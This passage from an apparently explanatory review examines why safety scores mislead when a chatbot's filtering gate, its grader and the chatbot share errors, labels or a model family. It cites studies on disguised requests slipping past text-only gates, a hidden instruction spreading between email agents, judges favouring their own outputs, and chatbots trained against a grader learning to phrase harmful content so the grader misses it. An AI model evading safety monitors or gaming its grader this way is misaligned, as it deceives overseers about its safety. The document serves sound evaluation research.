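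*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on how two sentences relate, such as whether one follows from or contradicts the other. The average correlation among the models was 0.39, with individual pairs ranging from 0.16 to 0.60.

The true unsafe rate in the example is 2.0%. If the misses of a gate and a grader were correlated to the same degree, the measured rate would be about 1.0% with Kohli's average and about 0.6% with the 0.60 from PKU-SafeRLHF. These are rough guesses at the size of the effect, because neither study tested safety classifiers on conversations and both counted all errors, not only missed harm.

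Two classifiers can make the same errors even if their developers share nothing. Suppose 10 of the 100 unsafe drafts contain a kind of harm that no current classifier recognizes, like the disguises that most of Yang and colleagues' graders failed on. The gate and the grader both miss those 10, and each also misses 10 of the other 90 at random. They then miss about 11 of the same drafts, so φ is about 0.44 and the measured rate is 0.9%.

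Shared difficulty may not be the whole explanation, though. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard each RewardBench pair was for a group of smaller open models, and the average correlation among the leading models hardly changed. The experiment does not show what causes the remaining correlation.

Errors overlapped much less between the leading models and the smaller open ones, with an average correlation of 0.07 on RewardBench. The averages that Hossain and colleagues report for PKU-SafeRLHF imply a correlation of about 0.16. However, the small models chose the right reply on RewardBench 66% of the time, compared with 89% for the leading ones. An evaluator should not choose a grader for its independence alone, because random guesses would also be independent of any gate.

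Some evidence suggests that using a different vendor can help. *DoGMaTiQ* reports that its grading method withstood a test for circularity when it used a model from a different family and tied its judgements to source documents. But the result is for both measures together, so it does not show how much the change of family contributed.

Researchers sometimes use agreement with a second classifier to show that a grader is reliable. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) studies how compressing a chatbot's working memory affects its refusals, and uses the guard model WildGuard to label replies. As a check, Llama Guard 3 labelled 200 of the single-turn replies and gave the same verdict on 186. This agreement makes it less likely that the findings result only from WildGuard's errors, but cannot rule out mistakes that both classifiers make.

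If WildGuard had filtered the replies in this sample, Llama Guard would have flagged only 7 of the 135 that WildGuard passed. This could mean that few unsafe replies got through, or that both classifiers miss the same ones. Only a reference that doesn't depend on either classifier, such as careful human labels, can show which explanation is right.

### How much of the safety comes from the gate

When a gated chatbot refuses a request, either the gate blocked it or the chatbot itself declined. The score covers both kinds of refusal, so a good score does not show that the gate works.

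Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) counted the two kinds of refusal separately in *0%, 45%, or 99%*. Their gates read users' requests, whereas the gate in the calculation reads draft replies. When a gate blocked a request, the chatbot never received it and the user got a fixed refusal. They counted the blocks by searching for that exact text, and used a language model to count the refusals among the remaining replies.

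The main test used WildGuard, which processes only text, as the gate for two open chatbot models that also accept images. Each condition used 100 harmful single-turn prompts.

| What WildGuard received | WildGuard's blocks | Chatbot's own refusals | WildGuard's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | All | 0% |
| The disguised request, as sent | 28 to 30 | 34 to 44 | 41 to 45% |
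| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

A deployed gate never receives the plain request behind a disguised one, so the 99% comes from how the evaluator set up the test. Zhang and colleagues note that all three conditions would have the same description in a typical results table.

The total number of refusals can hide a larger difference in how many came from the gate. With plain harmful requests in images, one of the chatbots refused 100 of 100 requests behind a gate that can read images and 91 of 100 behind a text-only gate. The image-reading gate produced 99 of the 100 refusals, while the text-only gate produced none of the 91.

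*ChannelGuard* (2026) calls this kind of safety "borrowed". Against one kind of attack, its gate blocked 20 runs with GPT-5, 11 with Qwen and none with Llama. Llama still leaked nothing because it rejected the attack itself. If the developer replaced Llama with a more compliant model, the gate might not stop the attack.

A gate's share of the refusals also doesn't measure its effect, because the chatbot would have refused some of the blocked requests anyway. When WildGuard received the disguised requests as sent, it blocked 28 to 30 out of 100, but the share of prompts that led to a harmful reply fell by only 9 to 20 percentage points compared with no gate. Roughly a third to two thirds of the blocks prevented a harmful reply, depending on the chatbot and the disguise. To measure a gate's effect, an evaluator therefore also has to run the chatbot without it.

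Counting the gate's blocks also helps an evaluator judge how much circularity matters. If the gate blocked nothing, it removed none of the unsafe replies that a related grader would have recognized, so the grader's sensitivity is the same as it would be without the gate.

### Perfect agreement with the wrong labels

A filter and a grader can agree perfectly and still both be wrong about what is safe. Xiao proves that even a perfect AUROC on a grader's labels does not guarantee any particular AUROC on the true labels.

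Suppose a gate's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the grader labels every reply that scores above 0.5 as unsafe. Measured against those labels, the gate's AUROC is 1. But if each label is correct only with probability a, whatever the score, then a truly unsafe reply scores above 0.5 with probability a, and a truly safe reply scores below 0.5 with the same probability.

The gate ranks the two replies correctly whenever the unsafe one is in the upper half and the safe one is in the lower half, which has probability a². With probability 2a(1 − a), both are in the same half, and the gate ranks them correctly half the time. In the remaining cases, it always ranks them wrongly. The true AUROC is therefore

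a² + a(1 − a) = a.

If the grader is right 70% of the time, the gate's true AUROC is 0.7. If the grader is right half the time, the gate is no better than guessing, even though its AUROC measured against the grader's labels is still perfect. A gate with a perfect measured AUROC may still be good. Xiao also shows that the measured and true AUROCs must be close if the gate's scores for truly safe and unsafe replies are distributed much like its scores for replies the grader labels safe and unsafe. But an evaluator cannot check this similarity without true labels.

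The proof accompanies a test of DonkeyRail, a guardrail for AI agents that write emails. DonkeyRail measures how closely an agent's reply resembles the emails the agent has read, to detect malicious instructions that spread from one agent to the next. The original test set labeled a reply malicious if it contained a particular phrase, and DonkeyRail's AUROC on those labels was 0.998.

Xiao instead checked what the replies did. The test used a hidden instruction to do a harmless calculation and pass the instruction on, and Xiao counted a reply as spreading it if the next two agents both did the calculation. With one language model, 19 of 72 replies spread the instruction, and DonkeyRail missed 8 of them. It also flagged 70 of 192 legitimate replies, nearly all of which quoted an email or reused a template at the user's request. Over this test and an earlier one, its AUROC for separating the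 replies that spread the instruction from the legitimate ones was 0.53.

The labels may not fully explain the fall from 0.998 to 0.53, because the emails also differed. The test covers only one guardrail and one kind of instruction, and with a second language model no reply spread the instruction. Still, in this case a nearly perfect result on convenient labels gave little information about the behaviour the guardrail was supposed to stop.

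### When reuse is legitimate

Running the gate's own classifier over a chatbot's replies is a good way to check that the gate works as specified. If the gate is installed correctly, the classifier should flag 0% of the replies under the same settings. If it flags 3 of 1,000, some of those replies may have bypassed the gate, or the gate may be running an old version of the classifier or receiving a shortened history. Because this check tests the installation, a developer should not report the 0% as the chatbot's unsafe rate.

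Reuse also makes sense when the goal is to match the classifier's decisions. Dietz and colleagues point out that BM25, a standard formula for ranking documents, would get a perfect score if its ten highest-ranked documents counted as the relevant ones. They reject this as an evaluation but allow it in limited cases, such as making a system more efficient. Similarly, a developer who wants to replace a large gate with a cheaper one can use the large gate's verdicts as reference labels to check whether the cheaper one makes the same decisions.

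A developer can also use the classifier to help track a fixed system over time, by running it on the drafts before the gate replaces any. In the example, the gate blocks 8% of drafts. If that rises to 12% after new users arrive, and the gate still misses 20% of unsafe drafts, then the share of unsafe drafts has risen from 10% to 15%, and the share of drafts that are unsafe and reach users has risen from 2% to 3%.

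The system has to stay fixed because a new version of the chatbot might write in a different style, which can change the classifier's error rates. Even with a fixed system, the block rate reflects only harm that the classifier can recognize. If the new users ask for something the classifier always misses, more unsafe replies will reach them and the block rate won't rise.

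## When grader and chatbot share labels, a teacher model or a model family

A source shared by a grader and a chatbot is harder to find than a shared gate, because most developers don't disclose their training data.

### How a shared source reaches the score

Suppose a large model, the teacher, mistakes possessiveness for affection. When an AI companion tells a lonely user that he doesn't need his friends now that he has her, the teacher labels the reply safe. A developer trains a small classifier on the teacher's labels, uses it to filter the chatbot's replies, and then uses the teacher to grade the chatbot. The classifier lets the possessive replies through because it learned to label them safe, and the teacher passes them because of the same error.

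This matters most when an evaluator compares two gates. Suppose a chatbot drafts 1,000 replies, of which 100 are unsafe, including 15 possessive ones. The teacher recognizes every unsafe reply except the possessive ones and never flags a safe one. The gate that learned from the teacher misses all 15 possessive replies and 5 other unsafe ones. A second gate, which learned from human labels, also misses 20 unsafe replies, but only 3 of them are possessive.

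| Gate learned from | Unsafe replies that reach users | Flagged by the teacher | Measured unsafe rate | True unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher's labels | 20 | 5 | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| Human labels | 20 | 17 | 1.7% | 2.0% |

The two gates are equally good, but the rival looks more than three times worse.

A similar problem can arise when one model writes both the training and the test conversations, because a classifier can learn how that model writes about danger, which may differ from how people do. A possible example comes from Mila, a Canadian AI research institute, and ROOST, an organization for open-source safety tools. ROOST's *Mila’s Suicide Prevention Guardrail* announces a small classifier for flagging chatbot replies that encourage or assist suicide. The classifier's F1 was 0.99 on 1,200 held-out synthetic examples, and its recall was about 0.89 on a smaller set of handcrafted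 examples.

An F1 of 0.99 requires recall of at least 97%, so the share of harmful replies that the classifier missed rose from at most 3% to about 11%. The handcrafted examples were deliberately indirect or coded, so their difficulty probably explains part of the rise. The classifier had not seen the held-out examples in training, but they could still closely resemble the training data. The classifier judges single replies, and ROOST's list of remaining work includes checking that the dataset works for real chatbot output.

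A chatbot can also learn directly from its grader. Developers often train small chatbots on replies written by a larger model, and evaluators often use that same model as the grader. The small chatbot picks up the larger model's tone and formatting, and perhaps its standards for what is acceptable.

Two models built on the same base model can make the same mistakes even if neither was trained on the other's output. If the base model mistakes a certain coded threat for small talk, a chatbot built on it may continue the conversation as normal, and a classifier built on it may label the chatbot's reply safe.

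Finally, the chatbot and the grader may follow the same written policy. Some of the resulting agreement is desirable, since the developer wants the chatbot to follow the policy and the grader to check that it does. But if the policy leaves out a kind of harm, neither will treat it as harmful. Using human graders doesn't solve this if they get the same policy.

### Preference leakage

The most detailed experiments on a shared teacher are in *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which studied answer quality rather than safety. It examined what happens when a judge grades a student model that learned from the judge or from a related model.

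Their definition involves three models. A generator G writes training data, a student learns from it, and a judge J gives a score to each of the student's replies y to a prompt x. Preference leakage occurs when

E[score_J(y | x)] > E[score_J′(y | x)],

where J is related to G, and J′ is an unrelated judge that is equally good at assessing quality. E is the average over prompts and the student's replies. The extra score has to come from features that the student inherited from G and that J happens to like, such as style, format or wording.

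Li and colleagues count J and G as related if they are the same model, if one inherits from the other (through fine-tuning or by learning from its outputs), or if they belong to the same model family, like two versions of GPT.

The definition is hard to apply directly, because a judge J′ that is merely stricter than J would also satisfy the inequality. The experiments avoid this by having two teachers each judge both students. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each wrote replies to the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers then trained three copies of Mistral 7B, one on each teacher's replies, and did the same with Qwen2.5 14B. They started from versions not yet trained as assistants, which reduced the risk that the students had already learned from another chatbot. The teachers then compared pairs of students on two sets of general questions, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

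Let W(i, j) be the share of comparisons that student i wins when teacher j judges, and let A(i) be the average of W(i, i) and W(i, j). The preference leakage score for students i and j is

½ × [(W(i, i) − A(i)) / A(i) + (W(j, j) − A(j)) / A(j)].

For example, suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's student 60% of the time when GPT-4o judges, but 40% of the time when Gemini judges. Its average win rate is 50%, and its win rate with GPT-4o as judge is 20% higher than that average. If there are no ties, Gemini's student also wins 60% of the time with its own teacher as judge and 40% with the other, so the leakage score is 20%. A judge that is strict with everyone doesn't raise the score, because it still has to choose a winner.

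The table shows the scores averaged over the two sets of questions.

| Teachers, also the judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The highest score on a single set of questions was 37.1%. For two evenly matched students, that score would mean each wins about 69% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 31% when the other teacher does.

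The effect almost disappeared for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, but this does not show that either judge is fair, because the score measures only how far the two judges disagree. If both judges rate the same style highly, neither will favour its own student over the other's, but both might favour these two students over a third that writes differently.

Li and colleagues then varied how the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data, using Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair.

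| Relation between judge and writer of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had learned from the judge; new prompts | 22.3% |
| The writer had learned from the judge; same prompts | 19.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The second and third rows are the most worrying for an evaluator. There, a Mistral model was first trained on the judge's replies and then generated the training data for a new student. The new student was not trained on any of the judge's text, but the judge favoured it almost as much as a student trained directly on its replies. A developer could therefore train a chatbot on data from an obscure open model without knowing that this model had been trained on the grader's output.

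Belonging to the same model family mattered much less. But the judges in the last row, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, were also older and less capable, and less consistent verdicts would lower the score even if the bias were the same.

How the students learned also made a large difference. When the teacher only chose the better of two replies, and the student trained on those choices, the score fell from 23.6% to 5.2%. When an untuned student saw four of the teacher's replies as examples in its prompt, the score was −2.7%. The bias therefore seems to come mostly from imitating the teacher's text. Sharing labels may still be unsafe for a classifier, because it is supposed to copy its teacher's decisions and can copy the wrong ones too.

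The bias grew as the teacher's share of the student's training data rose from 10% to 30%, 50% and 70%, and there was no level below which it clearly vanished. Within a model family, smaller students also got more biased verdicts than larger ones, possibly because they learn little from a teacher beyond features that recur in every reply, such as format.

The judges did about as well as guessing when asked whether a reply came from their own student. But the teachers' influence was detectable, since a small classifier could tell which of three students had written a reply 82.4% of the time. Asking a judge whether it recognizes a chatbot's writing is therefore a poor way to check whether the two are connected. When another model rewrote the replies to remove their style, the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair dropped from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting had nearly the same effect.

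All of these scores compare one model's verdicts with another's, but Li and colleagues also checked GPT-4's verdicts against people's. One reply in each pair came from a chatbot they classed as GPT-4's student, such as Vicuna. The share of the student's losses that GPT-4 wrongly scored as wins was 17.8 percentage points higher than the share of its wins that GPT-4 wrongly scored as losses. Adjusting GPT-4's scores with a separate set of examples reduced the gap to 7.3 points.

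The evidence from public leaderboards is much weaker. Three Vicuna models rank an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 is the judge, than on LMArena, where people vote. Such a small shift in three models could have many causes.

Leakage was smallest for questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and larger for writing and programming. Many safety judgements are closer to the second group because they depend on tone, context and how much detail is too much, but Li and colleagues did not test safety judgements.

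### Judges that favour their own answers

A judge can also grade its own replies. Li and colleagues cite 2024 work by Panickssery and colleagues, who found that language models can recognize their own text and tend to prefer it. More recent studies have tried to determine whether a model prefers its own answers because it wrote them or because they are better.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. The same models then ranked all eight answers to each question, with authorship hidden. For each answer, the researchers compared the rank given by the model that wrote it with the average rank from the other seven. Both ranks are for the same answer, so a model gains nothing on this measure by writing good answers. All eight models favoured their own answers, ranking them an average of 1.22 places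 higher than the other models did.

The bias was about half as large in conversations. The same eight models played the doctor in 200 consultations, with an unrelated model as the patient, and ranked their own consultations 0.53 to 0.62 places higher than the other judges did. The bias did not clearly change as the visible conversation grew from two to eight messages. Hiding the models' names did not reduce the bias either, and it became slightly smaller when Ansari and colleagues revealed the names for some of the single questions.

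These rankings concern general clinical quality, and the standard of comparison is other language models, not doctors. A judge may rank its own answer highly because it evaluates the answer with the same information it used to write it. If a model has learned the wrong dose for a drug, it may prescribe that dose as a chatbot and approve it as a judge. A shared factual error and a preference for familiar prose have the same effect on the score.

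Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains commas or whether code passes a test, so they didn't need a second opinion. For criteria that a reply had failed, they measured how often each judge wrongly marked them as met. They divided the rate for the judge's own replies by the rate for replies from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

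On coding problems, eight of the twelve judges had ratios clearly above 1, and GPT-5's was about 20. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its coding verdicts correct. A high ratio is compatible with high accuracy, because a judge that wrongly passed only 1% of other models' failures and 20% of its own would also have a ratio of 20. On simple writing instructions, nearly all the ratios were above 1, but only two were statistically clear.

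Pombal and colleagues also used HealthBench, a benchmark for medical chatbots whose criteria include some that bear on safety. Self-preference changed scores by up to 10 points, and GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4. It affected criteria about referring users to emergency care more than those about accuracy. But five of the twelve judges were harsher on their own replies than on those of unrelated models. The reference labels came from a vote among five models that covered every family in the test, which probably hid some of the bias.

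Direct evidence about safety verdicts is scarce. To choose a judge for their test of AI companions, Liao and colleagues had people label 390 multi-turn dialogues and compared three candidate judges with the human labels. One candidate, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was also one of the three companions. The reported rates and agreement figures imply that Gemini, as a judge, missed 4 of the 6 unsafe dialogues in which it was the companion, compared with 10 of the 57 in which GPT-4o mini was.

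GPT-4o, which comes from another company, missed 5 of the same 6, so what looks like self-preference may only mean that Gemini's few failures were hard to spot. Claude Sonnet 5 caught all 6 and agreed most with people overall, so Liao and colleagues chose it. None of the ten companions in their main test was a Claude model, which removes the most obvious form of self-preference.

Pombal and colleagues suggest that most models are related to some degree, because they learn from each other's outputs or from similar data. This may help explain why Hossain and colleagues found overlapping errors even between models from different companies. It is still unclear how to measure how closely two models are related.

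### A guard model tested on its teacher's labels

Liao and colleagues also trained a guard model, CompanionGuard, using labels from Claude Sonnet 5, the judge that scores their benchmark. For each dialogue the judge labeled unsafe, they found the first reply it cited as evidence. They used the dialogue through that reply as an unsafe example and the dialogue through the companion's previous reply as a safe one. They fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 on 16,846 of these examples and kept 857 for testing, so the test labels also come from Claude Sonnet 5. They acknowledge that the judge's biases may affect both the training data and the results.

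CompanionGuard gave the expected label on 73.5% of the test examples. Claude Sonnet 5 managed only 72.0%, even though it was also the benchmark's judge. As judge, it had read the whole dialogue and looked for one particular harm, but in the guard test it had to check the latest reply for any of 13 harms. Its accuracy and F1 imply that it flagged 146 of the 329 "safe" examples. Some of these may really contain a harm it wasn't looking for as judge.

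A classifier trained on labels from the same teacher model as the test labels therefore shares their labeling procedure too. CompanionGuard could learn that procedure, including its oddities, from thousands of examples, while the models it competed with had only written instructions. This may explain part of its lead.

Two outside datasets of real conversations with AI companions give a better idea of how much the classifier learned about harm. The table compares its F1 with those of Llama Guard 3, given the same policy, and a classifier that flags everything, whose F1 is calculated from the share of unsafe examples.

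| Test data | Share unsafe | CompanionGuard | Llama Guard 3 | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples labelled by Claude | 62% | 77.5% | 26.4% | 76.2% |
| CompanionHarm | 30% | 42.0% | 27.5% | 46.4% |
| AICompanionBench | 78% | 59.3% | 30.4% | 87.7% |

F1 depends on the share of unsafe examples, so the rows are not directly comparable. But CompanionGuard's advantage over Llama Guard shrinks from 51 points on the held-out examples to 14 and 29 points on the two outside datasets. Some of what it learned in training clearly carries over to real conversations. It is unknown how much of the remaining advantage comes from the shared judge, because the outside data also differ in who wrote the conversations and how people use the companions. On both outside datasets, flagging every dialogue would have produced a higher F1 than CompanionGuard's.

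### One model in four roles

MindGuard, the classifier for mental health conversations, has an even closer connection to its judge. GLM-4.6 simulated the patients in MindGuard's training dialogues and labelled their messages. When Farinhas and colleagues tested MindGuard as a gate in a working system, GLM-4.6 was also one of the three chatbots and the only judge.

In this test, a language model played a patient who starts with something ordinary, such as stress at work, and brings up a crisis at a set point. The crisis could be a suicide plan or a coded threat against someone else. The 145 scripts were each run five times, producing 725 conversations. When the gate flagged a message, the chatbot received an instruction to respond to the danger. An attack succeeded if the chatbot continued ordinary therapy instead of intervening immediately, for instance by pointing to crisis resources. GLM-4.6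 also judged whether the chatbot had encouraged or normalized something dangerous, which Farinhas and colleagues call harmful engagement.

The table gives the results with GLM-4.6 as the chatbot. The figures for gpt-oss-safeguard, the best general guard model in this test, are calculated from its reported reductions of 44% and 50%.

| Gate | Attack success | Harmful engagement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 13.7% |
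| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | about 14% | about 7% |
| MindGuard 4B | 7.6% | 3.3% |

MindGuard reduced attack success by 70%, and the remaining failures were about half as common as with gpt-oss-safeguard. The two were much closer on the psychologists' labels for single messages, with AUROCs of 0.981 for MindGuard and 0.960 for gpt-oss-safeguard. Llama Guard 3 did slightly better than gpt-oss-safeguard on those labels, but worse in the test with chatbots.

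The shared model could have widened MindGuard's lead. If GLM-4.6 does not classify a veiled threat as a crisis, it may not count a failure when the chatbot ignores the threat, and a rival gate that catches it then gets no credit. The crises that GLM-4.6 does count are the ones its labels trained MindGuard to catch. This matters less the more explicit the crisis is, since any competent judge would flag a suicide plan.

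But the larger gap has other possible explanations. MindGuard is a specialized model trained on conversations in which danger builds gradually, and the attack scripts follow the same pattern. The same team designed both the training scenarios and the scripts, so the test may suit MindGuard regardless of the grader.

The cut-off could also explain the result, since AUROC does not reflect it. The large share of unsafe messages in MindGuard's training data may have made it flag messages readily. Every conversation in the test contained a crisis, and neither measure penalized unnecessary warnings, so a gate that flagged every message would probably have scored very well.

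The two tests also measure different things. The psychologists labelled the patient's messages, while GLM-4.6 judged the chatbot's responses. A gate that misses the first sign of danger can still catch a later message and trigger a good response. A flag also triggers an instruction to give the kind of response the judge was checking for, which helps every gate, especially the one that flags the most crises.

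Farinhas and colleagues report similar trends for two Qwen3 chatbots, so GLM-4.6's preference for its own replies cannot be the whole explanation. But GLM-4.6 also judged those tests, and it had labelled MindGuard's training data. Farinhas and colleagues describe no human check of its verdicts and did not repeat the scoring with an unrelated judge, so nobody has measured how much of the gap between 70% and 44%, if any, comes from the shared model. They call the test an illustrative demonstration.

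### The same gate, judged by psychologists

*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026), a later study by an overlapping team, replaced the automated judge with people. Its safety layer started with a classifier based on MindGuard's method. When the classifier flagged a message, GPT-5-chat checked whether the danger was real. If it was, the chatbot received detailed instructions for responding to that kind of crisis.

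The team created 200 fictional patients, based partly on mental health posts from Reddit, and had a language model play them in conversations with GPT-5-chat and Qwen3.5-27B. The versions with and without the safety layer shared the same messages until the layer first confirmed a crisis, so earlier differences could not affect the comparison. Five psychologists from outside the company rated the 662 conversations, with at least three rating each one, without knowing whether the layer was on.

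The main outcome was whether the chatbot's response matched the danger. The table shows the estimated probability of each rating, after adjusting for differences between conversations and between psychologists.

| Rating | GPT-5-chat alone | With layer | Qwen3.5-27B alone | With layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proper response | 62.9% | 88.5% | 28.3% | 87.5% |
| Too weak | 31.5% | 6.2% | 63.9% | 4.3% |
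| Too strong | 3.9% | 5.2% | 6.5% | 8.1% |
| No real response | 1.6% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 0.1% |

The improvement is 25.6 percentage points for GPT-5-chat (95% credible interval 7.2 to 50.0) and 59.2 points for Qwen (39.3 to 73.5). The sizes are uncertain, but the layer clearly improved the responses in the judgement of the psychologists as well as a related model.

The study did not test any rival gate, so it can't show whether GLM-4.6 exaggerated MindGuard's lead. It also can't show how much of the improvement came from the classifier, since the check by GPT-5-chat and the detailed instructions may have contributed as much or more.

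Some shared sources remained. GPT-5-chat wrote the patients' backstories, checked the classifier's flags and was one of the tested chatbots. It might recognize a crisis more easily when the patient follows a story it wrote. The layer's instructions and the psychologists' rating scale both call for suitable crisis resources and continued attention to the danger, so a chatbot that follows the instructions will tend to do well on the scale, though these two requirements also reflect ordinary clinical practice. The team works for Sword Health, which developed MindGuard and funded the study.

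By the psychologists' labels, the layer recognized 92% of the conversations that contained a risk, but only 57% of the risky messages. A patient in crisis often sends several risky messages, and the layer needs to catch only one to recognize the conversation. The standard was also demanding, because a message counted as risky if even one psychologist flagged it. The earlier MindGuard test set used a majority vote, so the two studies' sensitivities are not directly comparable.

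## When the chatbot is trained or selected to satisfy the grader

A developer with a good safety classifier will want to use it to improve the chatbot as well as to test it. Optimizing the chatbot against the grader is the remaining form of circularity, and it can make the grader unreliable even if the two had nothing in common at first.

### How the grader's verdicts reach the chatbot

Developers can use the grader to filter training data by removing or rewriting the example conversations it flags. Xu and colleagues, for example, replaced flagged replies with a change of subject. The grader never scores the chatbot's own replies, so its influence is indirect.

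A more direct method uses the grader's score as the reward in reinforcement learning, as Qwen3Guard's developers did with Qwen3-4B. In a common version, the chatbot writes several replies to the same message and the grader scores each one. The training algorithm then makes replies with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose a chatbot writes four replies to a dangerous request. One is a good refusal, two are openly harmful, and the fourth gives the dangerous information in coded language that the grader doesn't detect. If replies get a reward of 1 when the grader passes them and 0 when it flags them, the average reward is 0.5. The refusal and the coded reply are both 0.5 above the average, so training reinforces them equally.

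Developers can also leave the chatbot unchanged, have it write several replies each time, and show the user the one with the best score. They can choose between versions of a chatbot in the same way.

Choosing the candidate with the best score usually reduces harmfulness, but by less than the score improves. Suppose each candidate's score is its true harmfulness plus an error, and that the two are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. The best-scoring of four candidates will then score 1.46 standard deviations (of true harmfulness) better than average, but half of that difference comes from the error, so its true harmfulness is only 0.73 standard deviations lower than average. With 16 candidates, the score improves by 2.50 standard deviations and true harmfulness falls by 1.25.

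### What training does to sensitivity

Suppose 10% of a chatbot's replies are unsafe. The grader catches 90% of these and never flags a safe reply, so the measured unsafe rate is 9%. The developer then trains the chatbot with the grader's verdicts as the reward. Training removes 95% of the failures that the grader catches and none of those it misses.

The unsafe replies that the grader catches fall from 9% of all replies to 0.45%, while those it misses stay at 1%. The measured failure rate therefore falls twentyfold, but the true rate falls only about sevenfold, from 10% to 1.45%. The grader's sensitivity drops from 90% to 31%, even though the grader hasn't changed, because the chatbot has stopped making most of the mistakes the grader was good at catching.

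An evaluator who had measured the grader's sensitivity before training might try to correct the new score by dividing 0.45% by 0.9. The result, 0.5%, is about a third of the true rate.

The assumption that every missed failure remains is probably too pessimistic. A chatbot that learns to refuse plain questions about poisons may start to refuse coded ones too. But it could also learn to phrase the same harmful content in a way that the grader passes. The table shows how much this changes the outcome.

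| What happens to the failures the grader misses | Measured unsafe rate | True unsafe rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9% | 10% | 90% |
| 95% of them disappear | 0.45% | 0.5% | 90% |
| Half of them disappear | 0.45% | 0.95% | 47% |
| None disappear | 0.45% | 1.45% | 31% |
| None disappear, and a tenth of the failures that training removed return in a form the grader misses | 0.45% | 2.3% | 20% |

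The score is 0.45% after training in every case, so it can't tell the developer which of them happened.

When the chatbot and the grader share a source, the overlap between the chatbot's failures and the grader's blind spots depends on what each happened to learn. Training the chatbot to satisfy the grader creates such an overlap, and more training can increase it. This applies even to a grader that learned only from careful human labels, because it will still miss some failures.

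### A toxicity classifier and human raters

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) was an early study of how a classifier's scores and human ratings change when developers optimize for the classifier. It used a language model that continues a piece of text, so its results are for single passages, not conversations. The grader was Perspective API, a commercial classifier trained on online comments that people had labelled for toxicity.

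They also used Perspective to filter the model's training data, because it was the closest match for the automatic evaluation. The strictest filter kept only 22% of the documents. Separately, they had the model write up to four continuations and used the first one that a second classifier rated clearly harmless, or the best-rated of the four if none qualified. They chose a different classifier for this step so that Perspective would not both filter the output and grade it.

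The table shows how often at least one of 25 continuations of the same prompt got a Perspective score above 0.5.

| Version of the model | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44% | 87% |
| Strictest filter on training data | 17% | 41% |
| Filter on output | 5% | 31% |
| Both | 1% | 8% |

At least three people then rated each of 300 continuations from every version compared. The average human rating improved as the Perspective score improved, so the filters had made the model less toxic. If the model had still produced a lot of toxicity that Perspective misses, the human ratings should have levelled off while the Perspective scores kept improving. However, the sample included extra texts that Perspective scored as highly toxic, and the toxicity it misses is in low-scoring texts, so a small amount could have gone unnoticed.

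Perspective and the raters disagreed most clearly about false alarms. After strong filtering, the raters judged that most of the continuations Perspective scored as very likely toxic (above 0.75) were not toxic. This was partly because real toxicity had become rare. If the grader in the worked example also flagged 2% of safe replies, 83% of its flags would be correct before training but only 19% afterwards, assuming that training removes none of the failures the grader misses.

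Some of the false alarms came from the word "gay", which appeared in 30.2% of high-scoring continuations from the model with the strictest data filter. Welbl and colleagues also used tweets in African-American English and white-aligned English as prompts. After the strictest filtering, Perspective found toxicity more often for the African-American English prompts (22%) than for the white-aligned ones (14%), but raters who read 100 continuations for each dialect found similar levels of toxicity in both.

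A model trained on filtered data can inherit the filter's errors. One model trained on strictly filtered data became worse at predicting text in general, with a larger decline for text about women than about men, and for African-American English than for white-aligned English. A chatbot can thus get a better safety score by avoiding a subject, and the score doesn't measure what users lose as a result.

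Welbl and colleagues concluded that it was unclear whether lowering the scores further would reduce toxicity as people judge it. Their study is evidence that a classifier can guide real improvement for a while, but that its remaining flags become less informative as the model improves.

### Training on whole conversations

In *SaFeR-Steer*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a chatbot that also accepts images, to stay safe over up to ten exchanges. The chatbots first learned to imitate 12,934 conversations that had passed a filter based on GPT-5.2's scores for every reply.

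In the reinforcement learning that followed, a prompted model called the Safety Tutor scored each of the chatbot's replies and wrote the user's next message, adapting its attack to what the chatbot had just said. The reward for a conversation was a weighted average of the worst reply's score and the mean score:

R = λ × worst + (1 − λ) × mean.

With λ = 0.5, a conversation with rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0.2 would earn 0.5, compared with 0.8 for the plain mean. This prevents good replies from hiding a bad one. But if the tutor mistakenly gives the bad reply a 1, the whole conversation earns 1. The algorithm uses the same reward to update every reply, so it also reinforces the replies that led up to the failure.

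GPT-5-nano judged the finished chatbots. A conversation passed if its average scores for safety and helpfulness were both near the maximum. The smaller chatbot's pass rate rose from 12.6% to 41.6% after training to imitate the filtered conversations, then to 55.6% after reinforcement learning, so most of the gain came from imitation.

Hu and colleagues don't name the model behind the tutor, which gave the reward, so it isn't clear whether that model is related to the judge. The judge and the model that filtered the conversations are both GPT-5 models. The tutor and the judge had different prompts, but both favour a similar style. The tutor gives its highest safety score to a firm, neutral refusal that offers a safe alternative and ends with a question, and takes off points for preaching. The judge gives its highest safety score, 3, to a firm, neutral and concise reply, and only 2 to a correct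 refusal that lectures the user.

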